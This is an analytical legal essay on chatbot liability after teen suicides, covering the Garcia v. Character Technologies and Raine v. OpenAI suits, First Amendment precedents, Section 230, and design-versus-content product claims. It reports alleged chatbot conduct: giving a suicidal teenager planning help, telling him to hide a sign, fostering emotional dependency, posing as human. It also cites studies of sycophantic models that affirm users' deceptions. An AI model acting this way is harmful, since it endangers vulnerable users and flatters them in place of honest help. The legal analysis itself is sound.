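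### A radio contest, an advert and a murder manual

Plaintiffs have won a few cases over speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station popular with teenagers announced where its disc jockey was driving and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers sped after him and forced another driver into the central divider, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable for negligence. It dismissed the speech defence briefly, saying the First Amendment doesn't permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

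The case shows that a speaker can sometimes be liable without intending harm, since nobody at the station wanted a crash. Later judges have read it narrowly. Croskey stressed that the station had repeatedly urged its listeners, during a live broadcast, to do something dangerous. Rubin thought the contest may have had only limited free-speech protection because it was a promotional device.

*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) also involved advertising. A client arranged the murder of Richard Braun through a "gun for hire" classified advert in a magazine. The Eleventh Circuit upheld an award for negligence because the danger was apparent from the advert itself. That court's rulings bind federal judges in Florida, so the case could have helped Garcia, although advertising gets less protection than fiction. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) says such cases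 are controversial among First Amendment advocates. Tone works for FIRE, which supports the companies' position on speech.

The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. James Perry had followed many of its instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse in 1993. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry to kill them because he wanted the $2 million from Trevor's injury settlement. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

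Paladin wanted to win on the First Amendment alone, so it conceded for the purposes of that argument that it had intended criminals to use the book. Judge Michael Luttig held that the First Amendment didn't bar the claim. He distinguished arguing for a crime in the abstract from helping someone commit one. In one of his examples, a man who gave seminars for tax protesters could raise a First Amendment defence for saying that the tax laws were unfair, but not for helping people prepare false returns.

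The Raines' allegations fall on both sides of this distinction. ChatGPT told Adam that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape, which is closer to the man's remarks about the tax laws. The practical help with planning that his parents describe is closer to preparing the returns. Luttig wrote that the manual was so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". ChatGPT could go further than any manual by answering Adam's follow-up questions.

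But the parents would struggle to prove the intent that Paladin conceded. Luttig accepted that a publisher with a large, undifferentiated audience may not be liable merely because it foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse its information. The Raines themselves say that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to encourage self-harm. Garcia argued, in a filing quoted by Law360, that the defendants "knew, or in the exercise of reasonable care should have known" what their chatbot would do. Luttig left open whether such knowledge or carelessness would be enough for liability.

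### Private replies to one user

Osbourne's record was the same for everyone who bought it, though the McCollums argued that he sang to the listener as "you", so John could have felt Osbourne was talking to him. ChatGPT was replying to Adam individually. Croskey had distinguished the radio contest by saying that the record involved no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A chatbot plainly interacts with a particular user, but whether ChatGPT importuned Adam depends on the messages.

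This difference matters most to negligence. A private reply still isn't incitement unless somebody intends the result. But courts have had two practical reasons for not holding publishers liable for harm to vulnerable readers: a publisher knows nothing about the individual reader, and it can't protect him without withholding the work from everyone else. Adam's parents say he had often told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could also have given him a different answer without changing what anyone else received.

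Privacy may also reduce constitutional protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court made it easier for the contractor to win damages because the report concerned a private matter. Jones relied on this case in her opinion about *Hustler*, but it suits a chatbot conversation better than a magazine sold nationwide. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a think-tank paper, argues that acknowledging the tragedy of Sewell's death doesn't require giving up First Amendment principles, and notes that the Supreme Court has dealt with Maoist propaganda and foul language. Those disputes mostly involved people addressing the public about politics. However, the chatbot's "come home to me" differs from the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet* because it isn't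 a false statement of fact.

The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2025) discussed Garcia on a podcast two weeks before Judge Conway ruled. They had filed a brief in the case supporting First Amendment protection, according to CAFE's *Cognitive Capture*, so neither is a neutral observer. Volokh imagined a robot that scans a library's books and puts them online. A reader with an unhappy love affair finds *Romeo and Juliet* and kills himself. Volokh thinks the First Amendment would bar a suit against the robot's owner, because other readers have a right to the play.

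He accepted that the rule might be different for someone who talks to one person and ignores warning signs, but he doubted that this applies to AI. He said a program is meant to speak to many people, even if it customises each reply, and it can't tell whether a user is suicidal, playing along or being ambiguous. He also worried that companies facing liability might make search engines hide news about suicide from anyone judged to be fragile, and make chatbots refuse to talk normally to people who asked them to. Tone similarly predicts that developers would block whole subjects because they can't review every reply.

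Volokh's point about ambiguity is strong for Sewell's last messages but much weaker for Adam's, in which he wrote openly about suicide. The tests by Peart and colleagues suggest that by 2026 some models could recognise even scattered signs of distress. Volokh's worry about over-cautious chatbots is harder to dismiss, because much of the burden would fall on adults. But he also suggested that the rules could differ for children when a company can be highly confident of a user's age, as OpenAI allegedly could be of Adam's.

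Tone would compare a chatbot's reply to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator in Pennsylvania taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. The state's supreme court held that the operator had no duty to refrain from taunting him, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide whether to listen. This reasoning is harder to apply to a 14-year-old in distress. Tone accepts that courts treat a stranger differently once the stranger knows about a particular crime and coaches someone through it, but he thinks developers can rarely foresee what one user will do.

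### Jane Bambauer's argument about duty

Bambauer thinks the important decision is often whether the company owed a duty. If it didn't, the case ends early, even if the plaintiff could have proved carelessness, causation and damages. Courts can therefore protect speech by finding no duty, without ruling on the Constitution. Croskey found no duty as an alternative reason for rejecting the McCollums' suit.

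People have always given each other bad advice, and the law usually doesn't hold them liable for it. In her 2023 article *Negligent AI Speech*, Bambauer observes that AI concentrates this careless speech in a few rich companies that are attractive to sue. Courts will have to choose an analogy for these companies, and she warns that the existing rules on duty could prove too broad, too narrow or both.

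On the podcast, Bambauer explained that careless speech is not one of the unprotected categories, yet people do win negligence cases over it, such as when someone wrongly tells another person that no car is coming. She would let a plaintiff win when the state's interest in preventing the harm is well founded and closely matches the facts. A doctor can be liable for words alone because of the special relationship with a patient, but she doesn't think technology companies have that relationship with their users. She was less certain about an ordinary person who sees a teenager become obsessed with their conversations and deteriorate. She asked whether that person might breach a duty of care by bringing up suicide, which the chatbot seemed to have done a few times unprompted.

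She also saw why a chatbot company might differ from a record label. A label knew nothing about the people who heard its songs on the radio, but a company that requires users to log in has a long record of what each one has said, so it may be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. She was disturbed by the idea of a library robot refusing to give *Romeo and Juliet* to a fragile teenager, but didn't want to rule out changing the law if technology became much better at recognising vulnerable people.

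Bambauer criticised Conway's ruling in a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* argues that a chatbot's words are speech even if the company is only giving users what they want, because Disney does the same when it makes a superhero film. In her conclusion, which Reason quotes, Bambauer accepts that Sewell would not have died without Character.AI, but denies that this is enough to give the industry "the duty to keep all people safe from their own expressive explorations".

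Garcia didn't need a duty that broad. A court could require a company not to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts once the child has disclosed them, and still leave adults free to explore what they like. Bambauer's best response is that a court would have to justify even this narrow duty by what the company could foresee about users like Sewell. She suggested that companies might show that their chatbots help more distressed people than they harm. That evidence would be relevant, but it wouldn't show that a company had been careful with a particular user.

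The choice of state matters because California judges weigh the consequences for the community, including the burden on speech, before they recognise a duty, while Florida's zone-of-risk test depends mainly on foreseeability. Bambauer's argument is therefore harder to make in Florida. By contrast, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes expanding the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injuries when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

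### Michelle Carter's conviction

In July 2014, Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, had pressed him to do it in text messages over the preceding days. When he became frightened during the attempt and stopped, she told him over the phone to continue, and she didn't call for help. Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter. A judge convicted her in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

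The trial judge relied on what Carter did after Roy stopped, when she told him to continue and then failed to get help. He didn't find that the text messages had caused Roy's death, because Roy had broken the chain of events by stopping. The higher court held that her words were integral to the crime of manslaughter and so had no First Amendment protection. Her lawyers objected that this reasoning was circular, since her words were what made it a crime.

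Massachusetts had to prove that Carter acted wantonly or recklessly, not that she wanted Roy to die. That meant proving she did something very likely to cause serious harm when she knew of the danger, or when an ordinary person in her position would have known. So a chatbot company can't distinguish its case from Carter's simply by saying that it wished its users well. The better distinction is that Carter knew what Roy was doing as he did it, whereas nobody has shown that any employee was following Sewell's or Adam's last conversation. Bambauer also mentioned on the podcast that the persona had earlier told Sewell not to harm himself.

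The Raines could answer that OpenAI's software had flagged Adam's messages, but a court would have to decide whether a score that no employee read counts as the company's knowledge. They could also argue that OpenAI was reckless earlier, when it told its model to stay in conversations about self-harm. That decision put unknown users at risk, which makes it more like the radio contest than Carter's phone call.

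*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's supreme court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, because they covered too much protected speech, but it kept the ban on intentionally assisting suicide, even if the assistance consisted only of words. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help, which is closer to assisting suicide than to encouraging it, though they would still have to address intent. The ruling would have helped Garcia much less, because on her account the persona's last message only asked Sewell to come home.

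## Telling a design defect from objectionable content

Parents who sue over a chatbot's words have to overcome earlier cases about songs, magazines and murder manuals. They can avoid much of that case law by claiming instead that the app's design is defective. In the Garcia order, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida distinguished defects in Character.AI from the ideas or expressions within it. She treated the Characters' human mannerisms as part of the design, although mannerisms such as stuttering or saying "Uhm" appear only in the Characters' replies.

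Conway relied partly on lawsuits over social media and dating apps. In the Grindr case, the magistrate judge had distinguished users' messages from the company's own choices, such as not detecting users' ages and showing the nearest users first. That distinction is fairly easy to make when the company designs the app and other people write the messages, but a chatbot company does both.

### Snapchat's speed filter

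The distinction comes in large part from Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the author but not Meta.

Plaintiffs responded by suing over the design of apps. The best-known of these cases concerns a crash in Wisconsin on 28 May 2017, in which three young men died when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour. Minutes earlier, 20-year-old Landen Brown had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users put their current speed on a photo. His parents and those of Hunter Morby, 17, alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour or more. They said the company should have known this from news articles, a petition and at least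 three earlier accidents.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived the parents' suit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021). Wardlaw explained that Section 230 protects a company only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. Snap met only the first condition, because the parents sued it as the designer of a product and it had built the filter and the reward system itself. Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted.

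In a footnote, Wardlaw said the parents could use Landen's last photo as evidence that the filter had tempted him, but couldn't blame Snap for publishing other people's photos of speeding. EFF, a digital rights organisation, stresses that the claim could not depend on what users created. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought Section 230 would still defeat most design claims, because in most lawsuits the alleged defect causes harm through other people's content.

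A Delaware judge took that approach in October 2025, in a lawsuit against Snap, Verizon and Apple over a predator's material. The judge held that the plaintiff's claims were really about content the predator had created, even the claims she had labelled design defect. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* covers the ruling.

*Lemmon* is of limited help to the parents in the chatbot cases, because Judge Wardlaw distinguished a company's design from other people's speech and wasn't asked to decide a First Amendment question.

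### The federal social media cases

Thousands of suits against social media companies are before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In the November 2023 ruling that Conway cited, she reached these conclusions on some of the alleged design defects:

| Alleged defect | Result |
|---|---|
| Weak age verification and parental controls | Could proceed |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Could proceed |
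| No default limit on the length of sessions | Barred by Section 230 |
| A feed with no end | Barred by Section 230 |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Barred by Section 230 |
| Timing of notifications about the platform's own content | Barred by the First Amendment |

She also let the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about the features in the barred rows.

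The Section 230 rows matter less for a chatbot, which has no feed of other people's posts, but the last row could help OpenAI. A platform's own notifications are its speech, and Gonzalez Rogers saw no way to require fewer of them without changing when and how much the platform spoke. OpenAI could make the same argument against a rule that limits how long ChatGPT may talk to a teenager.

### *Angelilli v. Activision*

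A federal judge in Illinois gave the companies more protection in *Angelilli v. Activision* (2025), a suit alleging that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* quotes the judge's view that "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying that Roblox's interactive features drew players into its world. The judge wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful" and rejected the claims on several free speech grounds. Goldman regrets that Conway didn't discuss the ruling, which didn't bind her but was recent and closely related.

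Character Technologies could argue that the Daenerys persona held Sewell's attention the way good fiction does. That argument works for features that are part of the story, but less well for a feature that would have the same effect with a different story or no story, such as a prize for logging in every day. A game that draws players in because it is well written may also differ from one that keeps them playing after they want to stop, but the judge's paraphrase of "addictive" omits this difference.

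### The 2026 verdicts and appeals

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, sent one of them to a jury. According to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*, she ruled in November 2025 that Section 230 might protect features for publishing content but might not protect others, such as the timing of notifications and the lack of meaningful parental controls.

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley G.M. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and found that both companies had acted with malice (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

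Kuhl, not the jury, decided the free speech question. In June 2026 she rejected Meta and Google's First Amendment and Section 230 arguments for setting the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that Meta's design features had caused harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She also noted that the jury had repeatedly been instructed not to consider content, Insurance Journal reported. Meta expects to win on appeal. It says the trial evidence repeatedly tied Kaley's problems to what she had watched and not to features such as autoplay, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Because the jurors were told to ignore content, the appeal may depend on whether the remaining evidence was enough to support the verdict.

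Kaley could argue that content didn't matter because addiction was one of her injuries. A teenager can become addicted to an endless feed whether it shows dancing or make-up. It is much harder to argue that ChatGPT would have contributed to Adam Raine's death regardless of what it wrote. If it had drilled him in Spanish verbs for hours every day, he might have been tired and isolated, but his parents wouldn't have their current case.

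A New Mexico jury had also found against Meta less than a day before Kaley's verdict. That case included an allegation that Instagram's algorithms recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*. But Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) explains that the jury found Meta liable for unconscionable trade practices over what it had said about safety. Such a claim doesn't require separating design from content, because it is based on the company's own promises.

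The appeals have so far settled less than the verdicts might suggest:

- In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram continue. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reported its reasoning that the alleged harm came from how Meta had designed the platform and not from the information it published. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) describes this as removing one of Meta's defences.
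- In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok without deciding whether Section 230 covers design. The judges held that the statute is a defence to liability and doesn't give a company the right to avoid a trial, so the companies have to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The opinion is in FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms*.
- In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school district isn't itself a user whom an app has injured, so the decision is a poor guide to a parent's claim.

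A New York appeals court ruled for the platforms in *Patterson v. Meta* in July 2025. Families of people killed in a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket had blamed the platforms' algorithms for radicalising the gunman, but the majority treated recommending posts as a protected editorial function. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees the recent cases as a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims rather than a wholesale retreat from Section 230.

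### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The statute fits chatbots poorly because it protects a service only for information provided by "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. Reason argues that when ChatGPT composes a reply, there is no other provider for the victim to sue. Chris Cox, a former congressman who helped write the statute, also thinks it doesn't cover chatbot output. Volokh and Bambauer agree with him in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, though they favour free speech protection for AI output.

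*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that Section 230 can extend to generative AI platforms. It cites a ruling that protected a social network's recommendations and notifications because they were neutral tools. An AI company might also say that its model only rearranges text other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that this defense should fail when the false statement didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also repeats Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, so by the same argument a newspaper columnist wouldn't be the author of a column.

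Section 230 could still protect parts of a conversation. If a chatbot copies a paragraph from a website, someone else provided that paragraph. On Character.AI, one user may write the description of a Character that another user talks to. The company could argue that it isn't responsible for the description. But Garcia alleges that even custom Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, so the company would probably count as a provider of the replies "in part".

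As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies. None had by October 2025, according to Peart and colleagues, and the nearest rulings since then concern other products or defences. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge let a suit continue on the theory that a platform can become a creator of unlawful advertising through its generative AI tools. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling is early and doesn't bind other courts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes *Bouck* and the similar *Forrest v. Meta* as part of a trend.

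AI companies have also fought defamation suits on grounds other than Section 230. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over AI replies that allegedly invented sexual assault accusations against him. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't properly alleged damages, publication or malice, and Adams did not list Section 230 among its grounds. Google might raise it later, but a company confident in that defence would usually try it early, because it could end the case.

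### Five features

If a judge could identify a defect from the records of a chatbot case with everything the chatbot wrote blacked out, the parents would have a design claim in a fairly strict sense. The judge would still see the times, the user's age, the settings and the company's training methods.

A missing age check passes this test easily, because the company's records would show that it never asked for proof of age, and nobody would have to read any messages. Causation is harder to prove. Sewell was old enough for the app's rating, so Garcia would have to explain what a different version for minors should have left out. If her answer is romance or talk of death, her claim would again be about content.

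A session limit also passes this test. The blacked-out records would still show a 16-year-old using ChatGPT until after two in the morning, and a limit of an hour a day would apply whether the conversation was about geometry or despair. A rule that ends the conversation after several self-harm flags is different, because the software has to read the messages to apply it. The evidence for a simple time limit is modest. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which heavier daily users of an assistant reported more loneliness and less socialising. But lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with, so the study doesn't show how much a limit would help.

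A persona that claims to be human fails the test, because someone has to read the claim. Still, the judge would only need to decide whether the claim was true, not whether it was a good thing to say. The parents could also describe the defect as a missing label, which someone could check for in the app's layout with the conversation blacked out. Goldman is unpersuaded. Discussing Garcia's claim about unfair trade practices, he says that Characters that insist they are real are part of the editorial content, and that the ones labelled as therapists sound more like gameplay than marketing. That reading is reasonable for an adult who knows the app is a game, but Garcia says her son didn't know that.

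A chatbot's trained tendency to agree with users is the hardest feature to classify as design or content. The company creates this tendency during training, before any conversation, and it affects replies on every subject. National Law Review calls the allegation of "sycophantic design" a specific criticism of the system's architecture. Bernard and Hendrix reported that state attorneys general have made a similar claim, describing sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependency.

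Researchers can measure a model's tendency to agree with users without relying on any single reply. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving others. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Measuring sycophancy still requires comparing what models said with what people said, but it doesn't favour any opinion, because a sycophantic model will agree with users who hold opposing views. The Raines would have a decent design claim if they could show that OpenAI chose a training method that rewarded agreement and that a less agreeable model was available. Their claim would be weaker if their only evidence was that ChatGPT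 agreed with Adam when it should have disagreed.

Calling a particular reply about suicide defective requires judging its words. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam to keep the sign hidden. If that reply had told him to leave it in view, his parents would not complain about it, even though the same model would have written it under the same settings. The Raines can try to use the reply as evidence that a safeguard failed, which is how Wardlaw let the parents in Landen's case use his photo. But nobody claimed that the photo had hurt Landen, while the Raines say ChatGPT's replies did hurt Adam. A jury would find it difficult to treat those replies only as evidence about the software.

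### Goldman's objections and the replies

Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical", both in the social media cases and in Garcia. He argues, among other things, that designing an app is part of the developer's expression, so the First Amendment should protect design choices as much as words.

The plaintiffs can answer that a speaker makes many choices that express nothing. A theatre's owner chooses where to put the fire exits, but a lawsuit over a locked exit doesn't challenge the content of the play. The plaintiffs also have some support from a federal judge, who in August 2026 again refused to block a California law that stops platforms using algorithmic feeds for children without parental consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms showing "interesting" content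 aren't protected speech. If the same is true of training a chatbot to say whatever pleases the user, the Raines' sycophancy claim looks stronger. But the comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot generates text rather than selecting existing posts.

Goldman objects that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That is true of chatbots, but it proves less than he suggests, because a judge can discuss what an app does without deciding whether its message is acceptable. For example, a judge can see that an app lacks an age check without evaluating any idea. The objection holds for the chatbot's last reply to Sewell and partly for the humanlike personas. That is a reason to sort the allegations more carefully than Conway did, and Gonzalez Rogers's feature-by-feature ruling shows that a judge can do so.

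Plaintiffs also have an incentive to describe every complaint as a design defect. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment can't protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI describes the same events as the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A judge couldn't settle the matter from either description and would have to ask whether OpenAI should have changed the system or given the gunman a different answer.

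Goldman also argues that the Constitution may prevent courts from making companies fix the alleged defects. The plaintiffs' stronger reply is to show that a state could lawfully require the fix. They could also say that a damages award leaves the company free to choose its own fix, but that reply is weak under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, because a large enough award works like a ban.

### Content-neutral and content-based rules

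Judges treat a rule as content-based if it applies to speech because of the speech's subject or message. The government then has to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny that few rules pass. In 2015 the Supreme Court used this test to strike down an Arizona town's sign code, which limited a small church's signs giving directions to its services more tightly than political signs.

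A content-neutral rule affects speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these rules, which means the rule must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the city wanted to control the volume, whatever the band was playing.

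Product liability law applies to ladders as well as chatbots, so it may look content-neutral. The Supreme Court has accepted that kind of argument in one case and rejected it in another. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), it let a man recover damages from newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it threw out an award against a church that had picketed a Marine's funeral with hateful signs. The law on inflicting emotional distress also applies to everyone, but the jury had held the church liable for what its signs said about public issues.

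So a court would have to ask what made OpenAI's conduct wrongful in each claim. If the Raines say that ChatGPT should not have kept a 16-year-old talking until two in the morning, the claim resembles the volume rule in *Ward*. OpenAI could still argue, as Gonzalez Rogers reasoned about notifications, that any limit changes how much it says. Under *Ward*, that would be a reason to apply intermediate scrutiny, not to reject the limit automatically. If the Raines say that ChatGPT should not have told Adam to hide the sign, the claim depends on the message, and they would have to satisfy strict scrutiny or show that the speech falls into an unprotected category. *Snyder* helps OpenAI less than it might, because Adam's conversation with ChatGPT was private, while the funeral signs in that case were about public issues.

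Requiring a notice that a persona is an AI falls under different rules, because it would compel the company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's adverts, the Court was fairly lenient towards requirements to disclose plain facts in advertising. Character Technologies would reply that a persona's lines are fiction, not adverts. A label outside the conversation would be easier to defend than a rule requiring the Daenerys chatbot to interrupt a scene to disclose that it is software.

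### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Goldman gave age verification as an example of a fix that no court could order, but he was writing before the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. The Texas law in that case requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do it, as with alcohol. He held that adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age, so he treated the burden on them as incidental, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two others, thought strict scrutiny should apply because the law singled out speech by its content, though she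 accepted that Texas might meet that test.

After this ruling, an app may be defective for lacking an age check even if the First Amendment protects what adults do on it. How much this helps Garcia depends on which conversations the check is meant to prevent. Thomas's reasoning starts from material that minors have no right to receive. Some of the sexual role-play on Character.AI may fit that description, and a state could probably require a check before a user reaches it. Sad stories, homework help and conversations about death don't fit it, and after *Brown* a state can't put them in that category simply because they might upset a child.

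A check that shut every 14-year-old out of Character.AI would therefore be harder to defend than one that moved minors to a version without sexual role-play. But the narrower check complicates Garcia's wrongful death claim, because the last exchange between Sewell and the Daenerys persona was affectionate but not sexual, and a filter for sexual material would have let it through. She would have to argue that her son would not have become so attached to the persona without the earlier sexual and romantic conversations.

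## How courts ruled on the early motions

Judges have decided little in these suits so far. By early 2026, one federal judge had let most of Megan Garcia's claims go forward, the companies had agreed to settle her case before any appeal, and a California judge had brought the suits against OpenAI together. The only confirmed ruling since then is about which court should hear a case, not whether a chatbot is a product or whether its replies are speech.

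| Date | Case | Step |
|---|---|---|
| **By early 2026** | | |
| 21 May 2025 | *Garcia* | Judge Conway allows most claims |
| July 2025 | *Garcia* | Conway refuses permission for an immediate appeal |
| 7 January 2026 | *Garcia* and other Character.AI suits | The parties announce settlements in principle |
| 3 February 2026 | Twelve California suits against OpenAI | Judge Murphy coordinates them |
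| **Later** | | |
| 13 April 2026 | *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Judge Seeborg refuses to pause or dismiss the suit |
| 15 May 2026 | *Gavalas* | Google asks the court to dismiss |
| September 2026 | Florida State University shooting suit | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss |
| 1 December 2026 | Coordinated proceeding | A local news site counts 33 suits before Judge Schulman |

### The Garcia order, claim by claim

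Garcia sued on 22 October 2024, and Conway ruled seven months later on motions by Character Technologies, Google and the two founders.

| Claim or defendant | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | Allowed, so far as it concerns defects in the app and not ideas within it |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Allowed on the same condition |
| Negligent design and negligent failure to warn | Allowed |
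| Negligence per se, under Florida's child exploitation law | Allowed |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Allowed |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Allowed |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed, but against Google only over its alleged access to Sewell's data |
| Wrongful death and survival | Allowed, together with the torts they depend on |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed |
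| The claims against Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Left open while Garcia gathered evidence on jurisdiction |

The dismissed claim made little difference to what Garcia could recover, because Florida's wrongful death law already covers a parent's own suffering.

The companies had also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported that Conway had rejected this argument, and Bloomberg Government said the same three months later when the Raines sued. Both were right about the outcome of the motion, but Conway had left the speech question open. A judge can refuse to dismiss a case on the basis of a defence and still accept that defence later, once there is evidence.

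### The refused appeal

In federal court, a party that loses a motion usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Congress made an exception for orders that involve a controlling and debatable question of law, if an early answer could end the case sooner. The trial judge has to give permission, and the appeals court can still decline to hear the appeal. Character Technologies asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida for permission to take the speech question to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

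FIRE filed a brief supporting the request. It argued that the output was speech and objected that Conway had analysed the question only briefly. It also argued that if the company had to wait for a final judgment, Conway's ruling might stand for years before a higher court reviewed it, and that no higher court would review it if the case never reached one.

Conway refused permission in July 2025. Her refusal decided nothing about speech and only meant that the case would continue in her court.

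The request fit poorly with *McFarlin v. Conseco Services* (2004), in which the Eleventh Circuit said that these appeals should be rare and should raise questions of pure law that it can answer without studying the evidence. Whether chatbot output is speech may not be such a question, because the answer could depend on how much the company's staff shaped what the Characters said. Conway had also put off answering it. A win for Character Technologies might not have ended the case. If the appeals judges had held that the output was speech, Conway would still have had to decide whether a claim about age checks or missing warnings attacked that speech.

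FIRE was right about the timing, though. The parties settled six months later, so the Eleventh Circuit never considered Conway's reasoning. An early appeal was probably the only realistic way to get a higher court's opinion in this case.

### The January 2026 settlements

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had agreed in principle to settle after mediation. Character Technologies and Google made similar agreements in four other suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, including the one over Juliana Peralta's death. The parties didn't disclose the terms.

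After a settlement in principle, the parties still have to sign an agreement, and the case stays open until it is formally ended. This may be why Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed her case as active in an entry last updated on 18 February 2026. It also listed *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a Texas suit over a child who is alive. A judge usually has to approve a settlement of a living child's claim, to make sure the adults haven't accepted too little.

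In a settlement, the parties agree on money and other terms without a ruling on who was right. By settling, each side avoided a risk. The Eleventh Circuit's rulings bind federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, so Character Technologies risked losing its speech argument in all three states. Garcia risked losing the product ruling, which rested on little Florida legal authority. The settlement left both questions unanswered for other families.

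### How much weight the Garcia order carries

Conway's order is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Even in Garcia's case, Conway could have revised it at any time before final judgment.

Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling. The Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent, even for judges in the same district or for the same judge in a later case. Florida's state courts can also disagree. Conway was applying Florida tort law to a new kind of product, so she had to predict what the Florida Supreme Court would say, and only that court can settle the question of state law.

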